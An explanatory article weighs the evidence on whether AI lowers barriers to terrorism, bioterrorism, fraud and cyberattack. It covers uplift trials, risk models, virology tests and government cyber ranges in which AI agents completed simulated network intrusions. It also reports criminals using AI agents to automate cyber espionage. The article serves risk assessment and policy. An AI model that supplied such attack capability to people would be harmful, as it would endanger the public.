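# Does AI Make It Easier to Turn a Harmful Intention into an Act? The Claim and the Evidence

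## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer technical questions, write computer code, draft plans and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Most people use them for ordinary work and study, but the same abilities could help someone who wants to hurt, rob or deceive others. Researchers, governments and AI companies ask whether AI makes it easier to turn a harmful intention into an act. Those who think it does usually say that AI lowers the barriers to harm. A barrier is anything that stops an intention from becoming a completed act: a lack of knowledge, skill, materials, money, time, helpers or nerve, or the risk of arrest.

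Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, states the claim for its gravest case. Extremists who wanted to kill many people at once, he argues, have historically lacked the ability more than the motive, since the wish takes no special knowledge and the attack does. Manuals have long circulated, but a manual cannot tell its reader why an attempt failed, and an AI model may be able to. He compares such a reader to the "vibe coder", who cannot program and now gets a working app by describing it to a model. Klempner does not think catastrophe inevitable. His point is that nobody can still rely on ability lagging behind intent. (He works at Alice, a company in the AI safety business, and so has a professional stake in the problem.)

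Others make the claim far more broadly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) applies it to phishing emails, impersonation, malicious code and dangerous knowledge, and adds that AI makes misuse easier to automate and scale. Such a broad claim calls for care, because lack of ability may well be what holds back a would-be mass killer, but it is much less obvious that it holds back a swindler, who may lack time rather than skill.

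### From a thought to an act

Professional threat assessors describe violence as the end of a path. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* divides the path into four steps: having the idea, planning, preparing and carrying out the act. Many people have a fleeting violent thought when they feel wronged, and most of them go no further. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation of the long (12 items)* cites an early survey which found that 68% of American undergraduates had ever had a homicidal thought. Because such thoughts are so common, they are a poor guide to danger, so "intent" here means a person's settled wish to cause a particular harm, not a passing thought.

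*Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, a survey of 5,726 school students in China, found a steep fall in numbers along the path from thought to act: 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% a plan, 1.3% preparations and 0.6% an attempt. These are adolescents' own reports, and the percentages should not be applied to terrorism or fraud. They also don't explain why most of the students stopped. Some may have lacked the means, while others may never really have wanted to do it. An AI that supplied the means would matter for the first group but hardly at all for the second.

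Four steps are too few to show what AI could change, because "preparing" groups activities that AI affects very differently, so the table below uses eight stages. Real offenders do not go through them in a neat order, and some crimes skip several.

| Stage | What can stop a person there | What an AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The thought passes | A conversation could feed the thought or help it pass |
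| Resolve | Fear, conscience, second thoughts | Encouragement, or the opposite |
| Plan | Not seeing how to organise the task | Breaking it into steps |
| Knowledge | Missing technical information | Finding it, explaining it, fitting it to the case |
| Materials | Money, legal controls, suppliers' checks | Some advice; a chatbot cannot hand over goods |
| Hands-on skill | Lack of practice | Diagnosing mistakes, though how well is in dispute |
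| Delivery | Reaching the victim | Little for most physical attacks, nearly everything for a fraudulent message |
| Avoiding detection | Police, banks, platforms, acquaintances | Advice on one side; on the other, a record of the conversation that a company may read |

### Advising and acting

Much of the debate developed around AI that gives advice and leaves the person to do the work. This advice can shorten the planning and reading, but it helps with later barriers only if it is good enough for the person to overcome them.

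An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps by itself. The World Internet Conference describes the move from supplying information to executing tasks as a general trend in AI, in business as much as in crime. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in August 2025 that criminals had used its models to perform cyberattacks as well as explain them. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which the attackers used AI "not just as an advisor" but to execute the attacks. Anthropic estimated that 80–90% of the effort was automated, with people stepping in at critical decisions.

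An AI agent supplies labour and skill directly, so its user need not acquire either. If a crime takes place entirely on a computer, an agent can help at almost every stage after the person decides to commit it. Crimes that take place in a workshop or on a street still require a person to do physical work for now, although laboratory automation has begun to reduce that need. Findings about AI advice therefore do not transfer to agents, and findings about computer crime do not transfer to physical attacks.

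### Three claims of rising strength

"AI lowers the barriers" can mean that harmful information is easier to get, that more people are able to complete a harmful act, or that the world suffers more harm than it would have without AI. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph. The first is the weakest claim, and evidence for it is by far the easiest to collect.

An experiment at Amazon shows how much even the weaker two can differ. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had 527 participants with little relevant training write attack plans for a fictional attacker, some with an unreleased model and some with only an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used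 the model. They also rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The researchers had set a threshold of 10%, so by their standard the model explained things well in all four fields.

The researchers counted the plans as better only if grades rose by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the grading scale, on the same measure, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier one. Only the radiological plans met the test. The chemical plans did not, although the model's instruction on the two subjects had earned almost the same rating. Evidently, either the chemical plans did not lack good explanations or good explanations were not enough to change the grades. A better plan is also still some way from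 a completed act. Nobody carried out any of these plans, and the experts estimated their chances of success from the written plans alone. Amazon then changed the model, and a repeat of the test found it below the limits.

The step from ability to harm needs some arithmetic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break risk into four factors: how many people attempt an attack, how often each of them tries, how likely a try is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, fold the number of people and the number of tries into one and write

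expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm of a success. If an attempt has to get through several stages, P is itself a product: the chance of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones, multiplied together.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who has started has a 50% chance of mastering the necessary knowledge, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a 5% chance of managing the hands-on work and a 20% chance of delivering the result. The chance of completing all four steps is 1 in 2,000. An AI that made the knowledge certain would double that to 1 in 1,000. An AI that raised success at the hands-on work from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten, to 1 in 200. If people already had a 90% chance of mastering the knowledge with a search engine, an AI that made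 it certain would raise the overall chance by only about a ninth.

This is why Anterola and colleagues argue that very large gains in information may barely change the outcome while the physical and practical stages stay hard. Their argument needs some qualifications, part of which they supply themselves. If there are several ways to get past a stage, the chance of getting past it is higher than the chance of succeeding by any one of them, so treating the stages as a simple chain understates the danger. New tools are also lowering some of the practical barriers. Even doubling the chance of success matters a good deal where thousands try every day or where one success could kill thousands, though it matters little where almost nobody tries and a success does modest damage.

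Harm can also increase without more people causing it. An experienced gang can use AI to send ten times as many messages, which raises N without changing P. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven, with no single factor explaining the rise. Their figures come from expert judgement and from AI models simulating experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They are more confident that tests of what a model can do are an imperfect proxy for risk. Conversely, if many people gained the ability to do harm but none used it, harm would not rise.

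Even where AI is clearly being misused, its effect on the total amount of harm is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but it was "uncertain" whether AI had increased their overall scale and severity. Recorded attacks had risen, but the possible causes included better detection as well as AI.

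### Uplift and what to measure it against

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the means they would otherwise have had. Those other means, usually the ordinary internet, are the baseline. Without a baseline, a study would credit the AI with help the user could have found in a library. A chatbot changes little by stating a dangerous fact that is on the first page of search results, even if a screenshot of the answer looks alarming. It may have saved the user an hour, but only a comparison can show whether that hour matters.

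Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) base the method in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* on this idea. They define "harmful capability uplift" as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They ask for at least three conditions in every experiment: people working without AI but with search engines and the other usual resources, AI working alone, and people and AI working together. The AI-alone condition helps detect cases in which the human merely passes on what the AI produced, so that the AI's role moves from advising towards acting.

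Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. When performance is measured as a success rate, U is what statisticians call a risk ratio. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has made a new capability possible. The warning is weak evidence when groups are small. If one person in ten can do a task unaided, a group of ten will still produce no successes about a third of the time.

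The field had lacked studies with large groups. The review in the same paper lists nine public evaluations of this kind, mostly by AI companies. Four do not give the number of participants. Of the rest, the largest had 100 people across four conditions, and another had 24 people in groups of eight. Only one released its data. Where the evaluators published ratios, they ranged from 0.94 (the teams with AI did slightly worse) to 2.5. Larger studies, including Amazon's, have appeared since, but nobody has run such an experiment for most harmful acts.

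With samples like these, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and they want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Their example is a fivefold improvement. That threshold seems too high for crimes that many people attempt, since a study just large enough to detect a fivefold improvement could easily miss a doubling.

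Organisations that measure "uplift" define it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any improvement in human performance as uplift, while the British government's AI safety institute uses the word only for bad actors' performance on harmful tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

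The baseline also varies. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, uses the tools available in 2021, before the public had chatbots of this kind. Uplift measured against that baseline includes everything AI has contributed since, whereas a comparison with today's internet counts only what a new model adds, so a series of small additions could each look harmless. Today's internet is also changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now contain AI, so people in the "internet only" group may unintentionally be getting some of its help.

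Results also depend on whose performance is measured. A novice is a person without training in the relevant field, but each study sets its own cutoff. Gupta and colleagues define a biology novice as someone with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree. Anthropic's safety policy refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees. A biology graduate would therefore fit Anthropic's description but be too qualified for Gupta and colleagues' study. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes resources more than education. Because definitions differ, two studies of "novices" may reach opposite results without contradicting each other.

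Much of what separates a novice from an expert is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly gain by practice or from a teacher. Klempner points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had ample money and motive but still failed often, because a written protocol is not enough to produce a result. Laboratory trials have begun to address the dispute over whether an AI can stand in for the teacher.

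Uplift also depends on which version of a system a person can reach. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and reports to the police that an AI company uses to try to prevent misuse. Researchers may test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it could do at worst, but the result overstates what a member of the public would get from it. The maker of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot monitor users or ban them. Anterola and colleagues therefore weight the same model differently in their calculations depending on how its maker releases it, though they admit that these weightings are guesses.

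### What each kind of evidence can answer

Tests of AI systems measure a model's knowledge or abilities. They are quick and repeatable, and they mainly provide evidence about access to information. Tests of agents can provide evidence about more than access, because an agent that completes the task itself doesn't need a skilled user.

To learn what people can do with a model, researchers need trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the AI. These trials are artificial because law and ethics rule out the real act, so participants do a harmless substitute task or write a plan. People in the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that a single trial provides evidence about one combination of model, task and people, not about AI in general.

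Records from AI companies and from forums where offenders talk show that people with criminal intent use AI tools. However, each company sees only its own users, and records of a crime committed with AI don't show how the same attempt would have gone without it. A case study of one attack can sometimes come closer to showing this, because investigators may be able to establish what the attacker knew beforehand and what the chatbot added. But it can't show how often such attacks happen, and plots that are discovered may differ from those that aren't.

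Only prevalence figures, meaning counts of frauds, attacks or victims, directly measure whether harm has grown. But a rising count does not show what caused the rise, as the cyberattack record illustrates. The history of earlier technologies includes decades of outcomes after a dangerous skill became easier to acquire, which the evidence on AI does not yet include. How far those outcomes apply to AI depends on whether it removes the same barriers.

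## Why easier means might, or might not, produce more harm

The wish to cause a catastrophe and the ability to do so rarely occur in the same person, which has protected everyone else. The main argument that AI will lead to more harm, which predates chatbots, is that a tool that gave the ability to anyone who asked would remove this protection.

### Motive and ability

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in the *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000). He noted that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require none of these, so that knowledge alone would let individuals and small groups do damage on that scale. He thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the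 American bomber known as the Unabomber, had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy also thought a breakthrough towards "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost any product, was quite likely within twenty years, but none had come by 2020.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the reasoning to AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers in large numbers. He grants that there are exceptions, such as Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. His fear is that AI will raise a "disturbed loner" to the ability of a trained virologist,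 who is unlikely to share the loner's motive. Like Klempner, he is thinking less of facts than of an AI that corrects mistakes, in his case by guiding an average person through weeks or months of work. (Amodei's own company sells the kind of tool he is warning about.)

An invented example shows how much the correlation matters. Of 100 million people, 1 million have the training for some attack. One in a million of the trained people wants to carry it out, as do 10 in a million of the rest. That makes 991 willing people, only one of whom is able. If a tool made everybody able, the number of people both willing and able would rise from 1 to 991. If the trained people were as willing as everyone else, 10 of 1,000 willing people would already be able, and the tool would increase that number a hundredfold. Most of the effect therefore comes from the number of untrained people, and the correlation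 makes it larger.

Amodei's view that more capable people are less likely to want to kill is a plausible guess, but nobody has measured the correlation. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research institute GovAI, assumes instead that an able biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely as an able science graduate to attempt an attack with a virus. His reasons are that biologists are more aware of the option and that a better chance of success makes an attempt more attractive. The two views are partly compatible, since Amodei is describing who wants to kill at all and Righetti is describing who would choose to do it with a virus. But if Righetti's second reason is right, an AI that improved a novice's chances would also make the novice more willing to try.

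### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's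 motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

In his leading example, Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and any science student could build a nuclear bomb from common objects, whereas real nuclear weapons require material that is very hard to produce. He argues that no government could have kept the secret for long and that many cities would have been destroyed. He calls this a "Type-1" vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them, is enough to bring about disaster.

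An easier but less destructive means can do as much harm as a harder but more destructive one. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. If those five people could instead make a disease that kills billions in that year, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single success would be enough to end it.

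He bases the prediction on the law of large numbers. If each of *n* able people independently has a probability *q* of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is arbitrarily set at 1 in 10 million, that chance is about 0.1% a year with 10,000 able people and about 63% with 10 million. The calculation assumes that the 10 million are as willing to attack as the 10,000, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

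Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He also worries that policies designed around extreme cases tend to be bad. His first point counts against claims of a steady historical trend, but less against Bostrom, whose black ball could be a sudden discovery that earlier data would not have predicted.

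### The arithmetic of an attempt

The chances of getting through successive steps multiply, as in the four-step example earlier. Take another invented crime, with five steps that an offender gets through with chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. If the steps are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

An AI that raised the second chance from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the total to 3.24%, which is 1.8 times as high. If the greater ease also led twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes would be 3.6 times as high.

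Improving a step that has a chance *p* of success can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/*p*. In this example, the limit is a factor of five for the third step but only 1.1 for the first. A very hard step elsewhere doesn't change how much the help multiplies the overall chance, but it keeps that chance low. If the last step's chance of success were 0.001 instead of 0.4, the same help with the second step would still multiply the overall chance by 1.8, from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

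But a general-purpose AI can help at several steps, and modest gains multiply. Suppose it raised the last four chances to 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. None would have more than doubled, yet the chance of success would rise 6.3-fold, from 1.8% to 11.3%. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought of the barriers to bioterrorism in this way. They did not believe that any one barrier stopped every attempt, and they thought removing several together would matter more than removing each alone.

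The steps are not really independent either, because people differ in ability. If half of all offenders have a 0.9 chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance, 41% of attempts succeed, because the capable half usually get through both. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 0.5, would give only 25%. Righetti uses the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations and is therefore probably good, which makes the eleventh safer than average. In his model he therefore gave people who had mastered the laboratory work a better than average chance with the practical obstacles that follow. AI might weaken this link by bringing less capable people through the laboratory stage. Righetti assumes that this roughly cancels out the help AI would give them with the practical obstacles.

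Relying on a single adviser also has drawbacks for the offender. A confidently stated error at an early step can ruin all the later ones, and an AI company that recognises the plan at one step can cut off help with the rest.

### Whether people would use the ability

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people may not choose to carry out an attack even if AI makes it possible. A contagious disease may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. The work would take months even with an AI's guidance, and he doubts that most disturbed people have the patience.

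Righetti estimated how long would-be attackers would persist, using earlier plots and a survey of specialists and forecasters, and checked the result against studies of dieters, New Year's resolutions and gym members. Of those who put in a month of work, he estimates that about 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. The forecasts also implied that most of the science graduates who would succeed today are among the few who would keep going for at least a year. To make a large difference, then, an AI would have to get people through the work in three to six months, before most of them gave up. That is a demanding standard, though AI is often good at shortening tasks.

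Amodei replies that a lack of interest is "very flimsy protection". Motives change, ideological terrorists can be patient (the September 11 hijackers were), and someone with a very rare motive has to succeed only once. He would still bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he expects the risk to be serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

The historical record doesn't show whether easier means would lead to more bioterrorism, because two explanations fit its rarity so far. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes that rarity mostly to technical limits and holds that many people and groups would be motivated if the means were widely available. The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants to commit bioterrorism. Both predict few attacks while the means are difficult,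 and their predictions differ only once the means become easy. Public records are also incomplete. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists thought that more than ten people a year really intended to use it.

The number of willing people is not fixed either. The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a permanent list of people. His *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant share of them, so resisting totalitarianism would reduce their number. His main illustration is a character in a novel, which is weak evidence for a causal claim. He is right that the number can change, but it can also rise. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to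 more than fifteen during the 2010s, and Bostrom expects that a first successful attack would give other people the idea. But Righetti cites research which found that COVID-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

The objection that few people want to cause harm is much weaker for crimes that make money. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that empower people with very unusual values from those that strengthen ordinary incentives such as money, which appeal to far more people. Fraud already attracts people for the money. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt, fraud becomes more profitable, and attempts can increase without any change in people's character.

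### The preference for simple means

Offenders who do want to kill must still choose a method, and most choose an easy one. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (*CTC Sentinel*, 2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin analyse this choice using the psychologist James Gibson's theory of affordances. An affordance is what something enables its user to do. A tree, for example, can serve as a lookout or as an escape from predators. What a tool affords depends on the user as well as the tool, and its designers may never have thought of it. A tool has a "false affordance" when it appears to help but does not. A chatbot's plausible but wrong answer would be an example.

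Glazzard and colleagues take two earlier checklists of what makes a technology attractive to violent people and reduce their nineteen items to three: capability, availability and effect. They acknowledge that nobody has validated either checklist. AI does well on availability because it is cheap and easy to use. On capability, they find that it makes propaganda and research more efficient, but they see little evidence of new kinds of attack. They doubt that extra propaganda would have a large effect, since people resist persuasion and more machine-made content leaves less attention for each piece.

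Glazzard and colleagues argue from history that terrorists adopt new means of communication early but prefer to attack with whatever is cheap, familiar and readily available. While political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles. By May 2026 nobody had been able to confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Glazzard and colleagues add that exaggerated fear does harm by diverting money and attention from more likely threats, and they think that fear of terrorists with such weapons contributed to the decision to invade Iraq in 2003.

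This is good evidence about how terrorists have behaved while the most destructive methods were difficult. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if AI made one of those methods easy, because terrorists who prefer easy methods would then have a reason to choose it. Glazzard and colleagues believe that chemical, biological and radiological weapons still demand a great deal of skill, while Amodei believes that AI is close to supplying that skill. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what AI can do, and tests and trials can help to resolve it. The affordance argument is also no reason to worry less about fraud, since a swindler who prefers cheap, simple and reliable tools has every reason to use AI. Glazzard and colleagues regard cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals as potentially far greater risks than terrorism with AI.

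### Help for defenders

AI can also help the people who prevent attacks or limit the damage. In the five-step crime, a defender who reduced the chance of success at the last step from 0.4 to 0.22 would cancel the gain from AI at the second step. Defenders can also reduce the harm from a successful attack, for example with a quickly developed vaccine. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends if protection becomes affordable.

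How much AI helps defenders depends on the crime. Amodei expects it to help little against a contagious disease, which spreads by itself while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. Much of the damage would come before the response. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, because he thinks defenders who invest enough could keep up with attackers or overtake them. Glazzard and colleagues observe that counterterrorism bodies can use the same propaganda tools as extremists, and that an extremist who uses a chatbot may leave behind warning signs or evidence.

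### Novices and experts

Amodei's loner is a novice, but trained people may benefit sooner. They know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and may lack only one piece of knowledge or skill. Suppose a task has five steps, and an expert has a 90% chance at four of them and a 10% chance at the fifth, while a novice has a 10% chance at all five. An AI that raised one of the 10% chances to 90% would make both people nine times as likely to complete the task, but the expert's chance would rise from 6.6% to 59%, and the novice's from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. By this reasoning, researchers who wait for novices to succeed will notice the danger late.

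Easier means could produce more harm by putting attacks within reach of the many actors who have little power. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attacks as a chain of independent steps. They assumed that powerful actors are few and weak ones very numerous, and that an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve as the actor's power increases. When an attack takes many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

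A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose one powerful actor has a 0.9 chance of success at every step, 10,000 weak actors have a 0.3 chance each, and all of them try once. With ten steps, the powerful actor can expect 0.35 successes and the weak actors 0.06 in total. If AI took over five of the steps, those figures would rise to 0.59 and 24. An AI that makes one step a little easier may therefore mainly help experts, while one that takes over many steps shifts the danger towards novices.

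Nelson herself does not think lone novices deserve most of the attention. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, call the field "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist and say that states and terrorist groups get too little scrutiny as a result.

### From uplift to expected deaths

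Righetti has published a model that quantifies most of these considerations for a single danger, an epidemic that an individual or a very small group starts deliberately. He multiplies six factors: how many people have the means to try, what share could make a known virus in a laboratory, what share of those would overcome the practical obstacles, how many would attempt it in a given year, how likely a release is to cause an epidemic of at least 10,000 deaths, and how many people such an epidemic would kill.

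He then supposes that a future AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus within three months, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans people write with its help as satisfactory. The table gives his central assumptions before and after the AI passes them.

| Assumption | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
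|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

He assumes that, for everyone, a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. On these assumptions, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (roughly one in 670 years) to about 1% (roughly one in 95 years). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over many years without an epidemic and a rare disaster. In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, and expected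 deaths reach about 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic is worse.

The risk rises about sevenfold although the number of able people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly able are in groups that Righetti considers less inclined to try. His central figures imply that trained biologists account for nearly three-quarters of expected attacks before the increase and only about a fifth after it. Righetti also assumes that graduates and other people become twice as willing to try. He bases this on his judgement that people who know their chances have improved may be readier to attempt an attack. Without that doubling, the risk would rise between fourfold and fivefold.

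In the model, raising both willingness and ability adds more expected deaths than the two separate increases combined. If only the graduates' success in the laboratory rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rises, to one attempt a year per million able people, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both pushes expected deaths above 100,000. A trial that measures ability alone could therefore badly underestimate the danger if greater ability also makes people more willing to commit the crime.

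None of the figures is precise. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. He asked six specialists and five forecasters with strong records to review the model and give their own estimates. Their combined median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, which is close to his, but they had read his estimates first and may have stayed near them. The specialists' median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, a far smaller increase than his. None of these figures accounts for new safeguards that companies or governments might adopt in response. The least certain factor is how many people would try. Righetti expects further research to reduce uncertainty about it less than about the other factors, although governments may hold private information that would help.

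## Tests of the AI systems themselves

How much an AI could help an attacker depends first on what the AI can do, and researchers can test that without recruiting people to use it. They can give a model exam questions, assign an agent a task, or pose as a member of the public and ask a chatbot for help with a crime.

### Knowledge of laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about working with viruses, including how to find out why an experiment has failed. Such troubleshooting is useful to test because it draws on tacit knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material.

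Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker earns the mark only by selecting all the true statements and none of the false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so guessing seldom works. Experts also find the test hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which developers describe their new AI model, reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images.

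In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the same test, although it got more than half of the questions wrong. The virologists answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. By November 2026, Beam's developers had ranked their model among the highest-performing on the text-only questions, which make up 107 of the 279 in the current version. The other 172 require images, and a model that does well on text could still misread a photograph.

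Virologists who score about 21% still grow viruses for a living, so a high score can't be what separates people who can do the work from those who can't. This makes the comparison with experts less alarming than it sounds. The result does count against the view that AI merely repeats textbooks. But a beginner in a laboratory doesn't get a list of possible explanations, and may not notice the detail that an adviser would need to know.

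Companies combine many tests before they judge how dangerous a new model is, and they publish the tests and their conclusions in a document called a system card. Anthropic judged in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

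Anthropic kept to the second judgement for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and at computation, but a poor judge of what was new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have crossed the threshold. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but can't check how Anthropic reached its conclusion from them.

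Some tests also become too easy to be useful. In a test of how well models can run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed able to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people, which makes a high score weak evidence of how well the model would influence real people.

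### Agents that attack a simulated network

Tests for computer crime can come much closer to the act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an agent has to break into or take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

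No model had done so before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had also completed the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower". AISI then built harder ranges. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described results on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

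| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
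| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

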